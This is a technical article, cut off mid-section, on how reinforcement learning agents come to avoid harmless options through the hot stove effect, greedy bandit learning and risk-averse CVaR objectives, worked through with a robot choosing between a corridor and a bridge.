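# Persistence of phantom dangers under avoidance learning in reinforcement learning agents

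## How an agent learns to avoid, and what makes a danger phantom

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns what to do by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. Nobody shows the agent the correct action. Engineers have trained such agents to play games, drive simulated cars and control robots.

A single wrong reading or a stretch of bad luck can lead an agent that learns from its own experience to estimate that a harmless place is disastrous. The agent then avoids the place, so it gathers no evidence that the place is harmless. This false alarm, or phantom danger, can persist indefinitely after its cause is gone.

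### States, actions, rewards and values

Suppose a robot goes to work every morning either through a corridor or over a bridge. In the terms of the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the robot's situation is a state, here the fork where the two routes part, and each route is an action. After each action, the robot receives a reward, a number that scores that step. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The value of a state or action is the total future reward that follows from it, which can be high even when the immediate reward is low. This total is not available in advance, so the robot uses a value estimate, which it revises as rewards come in.

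Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the usual rule for the revision. For a trip that ends on arrival, with nothing further to come, the rule reduces to

new estimate = old estimate + η × (reward received − old estimate)

where η, the step size, is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how far one result moves the guess. On longer tasks the rule also counts the estimated value of the next state, usually with a small discount for delay. A bad estimate for one place therefore pulls down the estimates for the places that lead to it.

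This calculation includes only the action the agent took. A trip through the corridor changes the estimate for the corridor but not the one for the bridge. (In a neural network, where many states share parameters, an update can also shift the estimates for other places, but the shift is not based on new evidence about them.) *Principles of Robot Autonomy* stresses that reinforcement learning breaks the assumption, made in much of statistics, that data are independent draws from a fixed source, because each action influences both the states that follow and the data the agent observes from then on. The agent then uses those data to update its policy.

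A greedy agent always takes the action it currently rates best. Exploration means taking an action for what it may reveal. In the simplest method, ε-greedy, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one it rates best. With two actions and ε at 0.1, it takes the lower-rated action one time in twenty on average.

Exploration teaches an agent about its environment, but it can also cause accidents. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, pointed out that random exploration does nothing to avoid dangerous actions, and that a bad one can destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, also starts from the possibility that a single action does irreparable damage, and concludes that an agent with too little evidence should prefer inaction to risk. This is reasonable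 for a robot facing an unknown bridge, but it also prevents the attempts that would reveal a false alarm.

### Cost limits and CVaR

Designers who worry about accidents often give the agent a second number next to the reward. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the standard formulation, the constrained Markov decision process. Every action carries a cost, for instance 1 for entering an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, and the agent has to

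maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is a limit that the designer sets. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, raises λ while the agent exceeds the limit, and lowers it while there is room to spare. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the price of violating the constraint.

The agent must predict cost before it acts, so it learns a cost critic, a model that predicts future harm or constraint violation from a state and an action. Some methods use these predictions to block actions. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) mentions several that filter out any action whose likelihood of failure is above a threshold. A cost critic that learns from the agent's own experience can have the same errors as a value estimate.

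A limit on expected cost restricts only the average over many episodes and does not forbid individual violations, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes explicit. A policy that often does slight harm and a policy that very rarely does terrible harm can both satisfy it. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces expected cost with conditional value at risk, a measure of the bad tail of the cost distribution.

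CVaR at level α is the average outcome within the worst α fraction of outcomes. For rewards, where low numbers are bad,

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du

where q(u) is the u-quantile, the outcome below which a fraction u of all outcomes lies. At α = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As α shrinks towards 0, it approaches the worst case. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Rockafellar and Uryasev, in work from 2000, with a form of the measure that is convenient to optimise. Notation varies. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, work with losses, so that high numbers are bad, and count α from the other end: a level of 0.95 in their formula is a level of 0.05 here.

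CVaR is attractive because it gives more weight to rare, large losses than the average does. Suppose one route always gives a reward of 5, while another gives 10 on 99 trips out of 100 and −90, for a collapse, on the remaining one. The risky route averages 9, so an agent that maximises average reward takes it. An agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.05 takes the steady route, because it considers only the worst five trips in a hundred. On the risky route these are one collapse and four ordinary crossings, so the CVaR is (−90 + 4 × 10) / 5 = −10, against 5 for the steady route. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed risk-sensitive objectives among the possible defences against rare catastrophes, and reported that researchers had not yet tried such methods with deep neural networks. McCarthy and colleagues now test several agents that combine the two.

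However, Pérez Mendoza and Godin note that at strict levels, only a small fraction of training observations inform the tail estimate. At α = 0.05, only five of a hundred trips count toward it, so one false reading among those five has a fifth of the weight.

### The corridor and the bridge

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 5 for each trip through the corridor and 10 for each trip over the bridge. It already knows the corridor's reward. The bridge is sound and will remain so. On the robot's tenth crossing, however, a faulty sensor records a collapse, and the robot logs a reward of −90 instead of 10. The fault never recurs. The robot is a greedy agent that estimates the bridge's value by averaging the rewards it has logged there.

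1. The estimate becomes false. Nine rewards of 10 and one of −90 average to 0. (The update rule gives the same result with a step size of 0.1: 10 + 0.1 × (−90 − 10) = 0.)
2. The robot avoids the bridge. It compares 0 with 5 and takes the corridor.
3. No new data about the bridge arrive. The corridor pays 5, as the robot expected, and would pay 5 whether the bridge were sound, rotten or gone.
4. The estimate stays as it was. With no further crossing to average in, the bridge still stands at 0 the next morning, and the robot is back at the second step.

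Repairing the sensor does not change the robot's estimate, because the −90 is already in the log. The effect of the false reading depends on how many crossings the robot had already logged. After twenty good crossings, a false collapse would have left the average at about 5.2, still above the corridor, and the robot would have gone on crossing. If the false reading had come on the first crossing, the estimate would have been −90. For a robot that uses the fixed step size, one false collapse takes the estimate from 10 to 0 however many good crossings came before. A cost critic that learned from the ten logged crossings would put the chance of collapse at one in ten, and a veto threshold of 5% would keep the bridge closed however large the reward for crossing.

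In *Rationally Biased Learning*, De Lara (2017) studies nearly the same choice with a person instead of the robot. A short path leads through grass that may hide a snake, and a long detour is safe. A person who takes the detour observes nothing about the grass, so in De Lara's equations the belief about snakes stays the same from one period to the next. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, a stable state in which an agent's beliefs fit everything the agent can observe while behaving as it does. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) gives an example of an agent that can remain deluded in this way forever.

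### Phantom dangers and missed dangers

A phantom danger is a state or action that an agent wrongly estimates to be catastrophic. According to the robot's log, one in ten crossings of the bridge ends in collapse, but in fact none does, so the bridge is a phantom danger. The definition applies whether the error came from a broken sensor, a run of bad luck, a careless generalisation from another bridge or anything else.

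A phantom danger can't be identified from the estimate alone. If a bridge really did collapse on one crossing in ten, its true average would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0, exactly the robot's estimate, and the same log and detour would be correct. The robot could distinguish the two cases only by observing the bridge, which it has stopped doing.

The opposite error is a missed danger, a catastrophic state or action that the agent estimates to be acceptable. On the bridge that collapses one time in ten, a robot has about a 39% chance of making its first nine crossings unharmed (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). Its estimate for crossing is then 10, and it keeps crossing. On average, it takes ten more trips for the bridge to collapse, and the collapse is logged when it happens.

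The agent thus corrects a missed danger faster than a phantom one, because it returns to options it overrates but gets no new evidence about those it underrates and avoids. Denrell (2024) describes this asymmetry, known as the hot stove effect, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. A missed danger is not the milder error, however, because the robot discovers it through a real collapse, which may destroy the robot before it can use the evidence. Plaut bases the case for caution on such accidents.

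### What a phantom danger costs

The most obvious loss is reward. The robot earns 5 a trip where it could earn 10, a shortfall of 1,250 over 250 working days. The shortfall doesn't appear in its log. The corridor gives the reward the robot predicted, so its estimates look excellent when compared with results.

The problem is worse when false alarms cover every way forward, because standing still then becomes the best-rated action. Mani and colleagues saw this in a small grid world, an island on which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into the water. The water is a real danger, but after early penalties for falling in, a standard value-learning network gave low values to cells all over the island, including safe ones. The agent moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until it reached the 100-step limit, and it failed to reach the goal consistently. When the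 researchers added each cell's distance from the water to the network's input, the agent learned to tell risky cells from safe ones and solved the task. This is good evidence that misjudged risk, rather than the difficulty of the route, held the first agent back.

McCarthy and colleagues report a similar paralysis in a maze with two paths to the goal, a short one with a small chance of a very high cost and a long one with a fixed cost within the limit. When the chance of the high cost was low enough, their risk-averse comparison agent could get stuck and take neither path. They attribute this to an overestimate of the long path's cost. The explanation fits the behaviour, but it is their interpretation and is less direct evidence than the island experiment.

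Counting accidents does not show whether an agent is avoiding a phantom danger. The robot in the corridor has recorded no collapses since the false one, so an auditor would find it well within the cost limit. But it would have had no collapses on the bridge either, because the bridge is sound, and the accident count does not show that its policy wrongly treats the bridge as deadly. The same is true of the agent on the island, which stays out of the water by hardly moving. To notice the problem, a designer has to look at reward or task completion as well as accidents, and even then a low reward may only mean that the safe route really is the long one. A missed danger eventually causes an accident that somebody has to investigate, whereas nobody has a reason to test the bridge while the robot keeps arriving undamaged by the corridor.

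## Why underestimates last longer than overestimates

The robot stopped using a safe bridge because a sensor failed once. Ordinary variation in rewards can also make an agent abandon a good option, even if nothing malfunctions and the agent is not risk-averse. This can happen whenever the agent returns more often to options that have gone well than to options that have gone badly.

### The hot stove effect

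People and organisations often look wary of risk and slow to change. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) suggested that this can come from how they learn, whereas the usual explanation is a trait such as risk aversion. A learner that repeats whatever has succeeded becomes biased against options that at first seem worse than they are, especially risky and novel ones. This bias is called the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burnt on a hot stove will avoid cold stoves as well.

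Denrell and March also found that the bias weakens when the learner adapts more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory, but these changes have drawbacks. With a step size of 0.04 instead of 0.1, the false collapse would lower the robot's estimate for the bridge from 10 to 6, still above the corridor's 5, so the robot would keep crossing. If the bridge had truly failed, however, the robot would need two collapses instead of one to change its route.

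*Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (Denrell, 2007) develops a formal theory of the effect. A learner chooses repeatedly between a sure reward and an uncertain one with the same average, and the uncertain rewards fall symmetrically around that average. The learner is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average, yet it can come to prefer the sure reward even if it follows an optimal learning policy. Under such a policy, the learner weighs what it might learn from another trial against the reward it is likely to lose by trying, so it stops testing the uncertain option after a bad enough run but not after a good one.

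### How unequal sampling biases an average

Denrell's 2024 paper gives an example that can be worked out by hand. An option gives normally distributed rewards with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice and averages the results. If the average is above 0, the learner tries the option ten more times. Otherwise, it tries the option only once more. It then averages all the results, weighting each equally.

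Suppose the first two results average +1. They sum to 2, and the ten further results add 0 on average, so the expected final average is 2/12, or 1/6. If the first two results average −1, the single further result also adds 0 on average, so the expected final average is −2/3. The two initial errors were equally large and equally likely, but the overestimate shrinks far more because it is averaged with ten new results, while the underestimate is averaged with only one.

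The same reasoning covers every possible start. The average of the first two results is positive half the time, and its mean in those cases is about 0.564. The extra trials shrink this to 0.564 × 2/12 ≈ 0.094. The negative starts have a mean of −0.564 and shrink only to −0.564 × 2/3 ≈ −0.376. The expected final average is therefore (0.094 − 0.376) / 2 = −0.141, although the true mean is 0. In general,

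expected final average = − [σ√k (h − l)] / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × e^(−c²k / 2σ²)

where k is the number of first trials, h and l are the numbers of further trials after a high and a low start, c is the threshold that separates the two, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

With the threshold at the true mean, the bias grows in proportion to σ, so σ = 5 gives a bias of −0.705. The bias disappears if h equals l, and it turns positive if the learner samples more after a bad start than after a good one. A threshold far from the true mean weakens the bias, because the first results then rarely change what the learner does. Complete avoidance (l = 0) strengthens the bias to −0.235 if the other numbers in the example stay the same.

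Most learners' final estimates are too low, so the low expected average does not come only from a few very low ones. According to Denrell, about 59% of final averages are negative. Roughly 37% of learners who start above zero fall below it during their ten further trials, while only about 20% of those who start below zero rise above it in their single further trial.

Neither the normal distribution nor the choice between ten trials and one is essential. If the true mean is μ and the learner takes n further samples, where n depends on the first average, then

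expected final average = μ + Cov(first average, k / (k + n))

The weight of the first results in the final average is k / (k + n). When a better start leads to more sampling, this weight falls as the first average rises. The covariance is then negative, and the final average is too low in expectation, whatever the distribution of the rewards. Denrell proves a similar result for a learner that starts from a correct estimate and uses a fixed step size, the robot's other way of updating. The bias fades as samples accumulate, so a learner that only cuts back on a disappointing option eventually reaches the right value, but one that abandons the option does not.

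### Learners who use the evidence correctly

An estimate based on three observations is less reliable than one based on twelve. Simple averaging ignores this difference, so the bias might look like a basic statistical mistake. To address this, Denrell repeated the analysis for Bayesian learners, who start with a probability distribution over the possible true means (a prior) and use the rules of probability to update it as results come in.

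The bias disappears when averaged across all such learners. Their final estimates average out to the prior mean under any sampling rule, because a Bayesian learner that expected its next results to raise or lower its estimate would already have adjusted it.

Most of the learners nevertheless end with estimates below the prior mean. In Denrell's simulation, the true mean varied from learner to learner around a prior mean of 0, with a variance of 1, and each learner took two first samples and then ten more or one more, as before. The share of learners who finished with a negative estimate was 53.4% when the rewards had a variance of 1 and 57.7% when they had a variance of 5, although only half of the options had negative means and the learners knew this. The estimates still average to the prior mean because learners with negative estimates have little data and stay close to it, while those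 with positive estimates have more data and move further away.

Denrell describes this majority as underestimating, but an estimate below the prior mean may not be below the true value of the learner's own option. With normal distributions, and given what a Bayesian learner has seen, the true value is as likely to lie above its estimate as below. Bayesian updating therefore removes the systematic error, but most learners still end up with estimates slightly below the prior mean, based on little evidence. A Bayesian robot would know how little evidence it had about the bridge, but it would still take the corridor if it chose by its estimate alone.

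### Options abandoned for good

Researchers usually study permanent abandonment in the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent chooses among several options, called arms. Each arm has its own distribution of rewards, which is unknown to the agent and doesn't change. Choosing an arm reveals a reward from that arm only. The robot's fork is a bandit with two arms.

Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, give a minimal example of failure. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and the other gives 1 with probability only 0.1. A greedy agent tries each arm once. With probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, the good arm gives 0 and the bad arm gives 1. The agent then stays with the bad arm, whose average reward falls towards 0.1. Because of the first success, that average always stays above 0, which is the good arm's recorded average, so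 the agent never tries the good arm again. It corrects its overestimate of the bad arm almost completely but never corrects its underestimate of the good arm, and it loses an average of 0.8 per round as a result.

This failure depends on an unlucky first try, so a longer initial record ought to protect the agent. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) studied how much it helps. In their model, two products each start with an initial record of N₀ reviews. Customers arrive one at a time, read all earlier reviews, buy the product with the better average, and leave a review of 1 or 0. Together, the customers act like a single greedy agent.

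The crude way to fail is for every initial review of the better product to be a 0. If half of that product's buyers are satisfied, the chance of this with 100 reviews is less than one in 10³⁰. Banihashem and colleagues showed that failure requires much less. The better product's average only has to start slightly below the other's, and the other's average then has to stay above that level. If neither product's true success rate is close to 0 or 1, the probability that no later customer ever buys the better product is at least of the order of

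(1/√N₀) × e^(−C·N₀·Δ²)

where Δ is the difference between the two true success rates and C is a constant. When the products are so similar that Δ is below roughly 1/√N₀, the exponential factor hardly matters. Four times as many initial reviews then only halve the bound. The constants are unspecified, so the result gives the rate at which the risk falls and no actual percentage.

For products that differ a lot, the exponential factor makes the bound shrink quickly, so a long record protects well against large mistakes but poorly against small ones. After a hundred ordinary crossings, bad luck alone is unlikely to make a robot mistake an excellent bridge for a terrible one. A grossly false reading, such as the −90, or a very short record is a more plausible cause.

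The same work covers pessimistic customers, who subtract √(η/n) from each product's average, where n is the product's number of reviews and η sets the strength of the pessimism. At any level of pessimism, even if it varies between customers, the failure probability is at least of the same order as for neutral customers, provided N₀ is large enough relative to η. Each new review of the popular product shrinks its penalty while the penalty on the neglected product stays the same, so pessimism gives buyers no added reason to return to the neglected one. Moderate optimism lowers the risk of failure but does not remove it.

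Customers who buy only once have no reason to experiment. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) lets each customer make several choices per visit, so that an early trial can improve later choices. Each choice also has a cost, possibly very small. In every version of the main model, permanent failure still has a positive probability for any fixed visit length.

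An agent that never stops exploring can't abandon an action for good, but it can still strongly favour one of two equally good actions. *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026) analyses ε-greedy with an exploration rate that falls towards zero slowly enough for exploration to go on forever. One action always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives a random reward distributed symmetrically around 0. Their average rewards are equal, yet the probability that the algorithm picks the steady action approaches 1.

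The proof tracks the running total of the noisy action's payoffs. While the total is positive, the algorithm picks the noisy action in nearly every round, so the total changes quickly and soon drops below zero. Once negative, it changes only in the rare rounds when the algorithm explores, so it can stay negative for a very long time. The algorithm's estimate converges to the true value of 0, but while the total is negative, even a tiny underestimate is enough to make the algorithm choose the other, equally good action. If the noisy action were better on average, the algorithm would eventually settle on it, though in the simulations some preference for steady rewards lasted for a while even when the averages differed.

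Jedor and colleagues show that a greedy agent can still beat methods that explore more carefully when there are many arms, a good number of them nearly as good as the best, and little time. The agent wrongly discards some good arms but soon finds another that is almost as good, whereas the robot's only alternative is the corridor.

### When disasters are rare

Bad luck on the first few tries is common when rewards are symmetric, but uncommon when an option is nearly always fine and occasionally terrible. If a bridge collapses on one crossing in a hundred, a robot has a 90% chance of making its first ten crossings without a collapse. If it does, it estimates the bridge's value at 10, although the true average is 9. In *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking*, Denrell found that this kind of payoff, with a long tail of bad outcomes, can lead the same adaptive learner to seek risk instead of avoiding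 it. This is consistent with the covariance formula, which describes the average over all learners, because a few learners with very low estimates can pull that average down even when most estimates are too high.

People seem to add to this error by relying on small samples even when they have more experience. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, compared this tendency with the hot stove effect in an experiment with 42 students in Kyoto. The students chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons and saw only the payoff of the button they pressed. One button always paid 3 points. The other paid 4 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, an average of 3.2. People relying on small samples would often miss the zeros and favour the risky button, whereas the hot stove effect would drive them away from it after a zero.

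The students chose the risky button 48% of the time. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, Barron and Erev had found 63% and concluded that reliance on small samples was the stronger tendency. Fujikawa concluded that the two tendencies were about equally important. In another task, the risky button paid 32 points with probability 0.1, so it again averaged 3.2 points against a sure 3. Both tendencies favour the sure button in this task, because a small sample usually misses the prize and the frequent zeros discourage further tries. The share of risky choices fell to 22%, compared with 28% in the earlier work.

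Students varied widely around the 48% average. Five chose the risky button more than 90% of the time, while three pressed it once and one pressed it twice in 400 rounds. Those four seem to fit the hot stove effect, in which a bad experience with an option leads people to avoid it. Two others never pressed the button, so a bad experience with it can't explain their avoidance. The comparison with Barron and Erev also involves different participants in a different laboratory, so the 15-point difference is weak evidence about the strength of the hot stove effect.

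*Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems* (Biele, Erev and Ert, 2009) found evidence against the effect in two experiments where the payoff probabilities changed over time. The typical participant did not become risk-averse. People were more likely to choose the risky option after losing on it than after choosing the safe one, so a single loss did not usually make them avoid it. Their choices fitted a model in which people rely on small samples of experience from similar situations. A changing environment, unlike a fixed one, also gives people a reason to retry a disappointing option.

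Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, note that the effect has been hard to produce in the laboratory with a single option, but they produced it with a set of related options. They asked 101 people to decide whether to harvest honey from hives whose bees varied in four visible features. Only bees with one particular combination of two features were dangerous. Participants who learned nothing about the hives they avoided later made the correct choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for those who always saw the outcome. On average, the first group estimated that 35.8% of hives were dangerous and the second estimated 28.2%, when the true share was 25%. The difference between the two estimates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Many in the first group seem to have focused on one of the two features and avoided every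 hive that had it, including harmless ones. No payoff was random in this experiment, so a phantom danger can also arise when a learner defines a real danger too broadly.

The payoffs and the length of the record determine which error is more likely. Phantom dangers are more likely when rewards are symmetric and the learner sees only the results of its own choices, or when the rewards include rare windfalls. Missed dangers are more likely when disasters are rare, but mainly while the record is short or the learner uses only a small part of it.

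The balance shifts with a long memory and more time. Suppose a robot survives any collapse of the bridge that collapses once in a hundred crossings. After one collapse in n crossings, its average for the bridge is 10 − 100/n, which is below the corridor's 5 whenever n is less than 20. About 17% of greedy robots meet a collapse within their first 19 crossings and leave for good, though the bridge is worth 9 to them. The rest slightly overrate the bridge and keep crossing. By contrast, every robot eventually leaves the bridge that collapses one time in ten.

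A robot that overrates a bridge can thus come to avoid it, but a greedy robot that avoids a bridge never goes back to using it. *Hot Stove Effect*, Denrell's overview of the research, uses the same reasoning to explain why people take fewer risks as they gain experience. Their chance of having had at least one bad result can only rise. If a fleet of robots with a step size of 0.1 had sensors that falsely reported a collapse once in a thousand crossings, about 63% of them would have abandoned a sound bridge by the thousandth trip.

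## How a risk-averse objective creates and enlarges false alarms

The robots considered so far compare average rewards. If they maximised CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes, a false record would carry more weight and take longer to outweigh with good ones. Other forms of caution create false alarms about a bridge that has no bad record.

### Where a false estimate comes from

An agent can overestimate a danger even when all its records are accurate. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) simulated a car that plans its route from a fixed set of records. A short route runs through three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, and a long detour is safe. If the records contain only one visit to a hazard cell, there is a 10% chance that the visit ended in a crash, in which case dividing crashes by visits gives an estimated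 crash risk of 100%. When data were scarce, a car that maximised its average reward steered around such cells, in some runs onto a longer route with four hazard cells instead of three. Across all amounts of data, it earned an average reward of 19.1, compared with 20.4 for the short route.

A misrecorded cost, such as the robot's false collapse, can do more harm than bad luck because it may not average out. If the fault recurs at a steady rate, more data make the robot more certain of the wrong number. Data processing can also spread one false reading over many states. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset without trying anything out. The method labels a logged step unsafe if a cost follows soon enough, using a discount of 0.95 per step and a cut-off of 0.5. Since 0.95¹³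 is about 0.51, a single logged cost of 1 marks its own step and the 13 before it as unsafe. One false collapse would therefore mark both the bridge and the approach to it as unsafe.

Warnings also spread to places that merely resemble a dangerous one. Tao and colleagues train a safety classifier partly on slightly altered copies of logged steps, each with its original's label. They assume that similar actions in similar states lead to similar numbers of violations, which is usually reasonable but fails where danger begins abruptly. In one of their tasks, a simulated four-legged robot runs in a circle and incurs a cost only when it touches a boundary. The computed danger varies more smoothly than the actual costs and covers a larger area. The researchers want this effect because it warns the agent early. Neural networks can also spread early penalties when nobody intends it, as happened on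 the island.

An agent can also carry a learned danger from one environment to another that resembles it. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) trained agents in several simulated environments and then moved them to an unfamiliar one, for example one where the car was wider. In one version, the agent learns which states are catastrophic in the old environments and avoids them in the new one before anything has gone wrong there. A robot trained this way on rotten bridges would also avoid a sound one.

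Some designers make the estimate too high on purpose, and they have a good reason. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, point out that an agent looking for cheap actions tends to pick those whose cost it underestimates. Even if the errors of a cost critic average out to zero, the lowest of many noisy estimates is too low on average. They therefore train several cost critics and judge safety by

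mean of the critics' estimates + k × their standard deviation

where k sets the strength of the pessimism. Suppose two of four critics predict no chance of collapse and the other two predict 5%. The mean is 2.5% and the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so with k = 2 the robot acts on an estimate of 7.5%. A 5% veto then closes the bridge, although no critic predicts more than 5%.

Tao and colleagues build the pessimism into the training of the critic. A generative model produces combinations of state and action that lie outside the range of the dataset, and the critic's average estimate for these and for unsafe combinations has to reach a set cost threshold. In their derivation, each round of training adds a surcharge to the estimate:

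(λ / 2) × (frequency among the unsafe and unfamiliar examples) / (frequency in the dataset)

Here λ is a multiplier that enforces the threshold. The rarer a combination is in the data, the more is added to its cost estimate, so a bridge that nobody has crossed can receive a catastrophic estimate even if no collapse has been recorded.

Löhr and colleagues keep the measured estimate and add a range around it. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are compatible with the data, which for a crash is simply an interval of probabilities. In the driving task, the interval contains every crash probability that makes the data at least 15% as likely as the best-fitting probability does. After k visits without a crash, its upper end is

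1 − 0.15^(1/k)

which is 0.85 after one visit, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. The car plans for the worst value in the interval. A perfectly harmless cell with the same clean record gets the same upper end, so it starts out as a phantom danger.

A credal set accounts for scarce data but assumes the data are correct. After one falsely recorded collapse in ten crossings, the same rule gives the robot an interval from about 0.6% to 37%. The interval excludes the true value, 0, because a bridge that never collapses could not have produced a log containing a collapse.

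### How CVaR magnifies one bad record

Suppose the robot has logged n crossings of the sound bridge, one with the false reward of −90 and the rest with 10. As with a single real collapse, the mean is 10 − 100/n, which exceeds the corridor's 5 when n > 20.

CVaR at level α averages only the worst αn records. While αn is at most 1, the false record fills the whole of that share, and the CVaR is −90. Beyond that point, the share consists of the false record and αn − 1 good ones:

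CVaR(α) = (−90 + 10(αn − 1)) / (αn) = 10 − 100/(αn)

This is the formula for the mean with αn in place of n. At α = 0.05, twenty crossings therefore dilute the false record only as much as one crossing does under the mean, and the bridge's estimated value exceeds the corridor's only after 400 crossings.

| Crossings logged | Mean | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −90 |
| 20 | 5 | −90 |
| 100 | 9 | −10 |
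| 400 | 9.75 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 8 |

The number of crossings needed also depends on the alternative's reward. If the corridor's reward were 9 instead of 5, the agent would need to cross the bridge more than 100 times under the mean and more than 2,000 times under CVaR.

A long good record therefore protects a cautious robot much less than one that judges routes by their mean return. After 250 flawless crossings, a year of working days, one false collapse leaves the mean at 9.6 but lowers the CVaR to about 2, so the cautious robot switches to the corridor.

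A risk-averse objective also slows recovery from a false alarm. A robot with ε = 0.1 crosses the bridge on about one trip in twenty while it prefers the corridor. If the false collapse came on the tenth crossing, a robot that compares averages needs 11 more crossings to recover, or about 220 trips. The CVaR robot needs 391 more crossings, or about 7,800 trips, which would take 31 years at 250 trips a year.

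If the sensor keeps failing, waiting may not help. When a fraction f of all crossings produces a false collapse, the mean settles at 10 − 100f, and the CVaR settles at 10 − 100f/α as long as f is below α. The robot that compares averages tolerates any failure rate below 5%, but the CVaR robot's limit is 0.25%. With one false collapse in every 300 crossings, the CVaR settles at about 3.3, and the robot stays in the corridor however much data it collects.

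CVaR is meant to give a rare disaster twenty times the weight, but it gives a false record of one the same weight as a true record. It can also underestimate the danger when the log contains no disasters. The bridge that collapses once in a hundred crossings has a true CVaR of −10, but a robot that has logged only ten safe crossings calculates 10.

### Learning only from the worst episodes

CVaR can also distort learning itself. A policy-gradient method runs a batch of episodes, such as complete trips to work, and then adjusts the policy so that actions from better episodes become more likely. The CVaR version keeps only the worst fraction α of the batch and discards the rest. Each episode it keeps changes the policy in proportion to

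return of the episode − q

where q is the return at the boundary of the worst fraction.

Suppose the robot makes a batch of 100 trips, half by each route, and the sensor reports one false collapse. At α = 0.05, the method keeps only the five worst trips: the false collapse at −90 and four corridor trips at 5. The boundary q is 5, so the corridor trips have a weight of 0 and the false collapse has a weight of −95. The 49 good crossings have no effect on the update, which pushes the policy away from the bridge. In a batch without a false reading, the five worst trips are all corridor trips with a weight of 0, so the policy doesn't change. Clean batches therefore don't restore the probability of crossing after a false alarm lowers it.

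Unlike in the hot stove effect, the agent has good experiences, but the update rule discards them. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) named this problem "blindness to success" and demonstrated it in a maze. The agent loses 1 point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching the target. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes 32 points on average. The long path has the better CVaR, although its average score is lower.

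During training with the standard method at α = 0.05, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch. None of these episodes were among the worst 5%, and the agent failed to learn the long path. In most training steps, the agent wandered without reaching the guard or the target in all of the worst episodes. These episodes all had a return of −32, so every weight was 0 and learning stopped.

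Larger batches do not solve this. If a fraction β of the policy's episodes share the lowest return, and β is greater than α, the probability of escaping within m training steps is at most

m × e^(−2N(β − α)²)

where N is the number of episodes per step. With β = 0.25, α = 0.05 and 400 episodes per step, the chance of escaping within a million steps is below one in ten million. A larger N makes it smaller still.

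Greenberg and colleagues combined two remedies. Training starts with α = 1, so that all episodes count, and α then falls gradually to its target. A sampler also makes difficult conditions, such as a guard that imposes a large penalty, more frequent. The agent learned the short path with the gradual schedule alone, remained blind to success with the sampler alone, and learned the long path with both. The method requires some control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible elsewhere.

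Later researchers have tried to remove that requirement. Luo and Delage (2026) review several attempts in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*. One mixes the cautious policy with a risk-neutral one, which works mainly where the two would choose the same action in most states. Another caps high returns and learns from all episodes, but the designer has to know the right cap. Luo and Delage instead add a term for the quantiles of the return, which the agent can learn from every episode.

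Luo and Delage tested the method in a similar maze, with α = 0.1 and only 20 episodes per update, so the standard method learned from only two episodes each time. The standard method again failed. Return capping earned high rewards but did not settle on the cautious path in every run, while the new method did so quickly. In a moon-landing task where one side of the landing area gave unpredictable rewards, only the new method came close to always landing on the other side. These are simple simulations, and Luo and Delage leave open whether their quantile updates converge from any starting point.

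These methods fix how the agent learns, but they don't correct errors in the data. One false collapse in 50 crossings gives the bridge a CVaR of −30 at the 5% level, so a learner that used every episode and optimised CVaR perfectly would still avoid the bridge.

### Known risk, unknown probabilities and biased estimates

People use the word "caution" for three separate things that affect the robot differently.

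Aversion to known risk is a preference about outcomes whose probabilities the agent knows. A robot that has seen thousands of crossings of the one-in-a-hundred bridge can be sure that the bridge's CVaR is about −10 and take the corridor instead. That choice is not a mistake, and more data would not change it. CVaR expresses this preference but does not create an alarm by itself, so a CVaR robot will cross a bridge with no recorded accidents.

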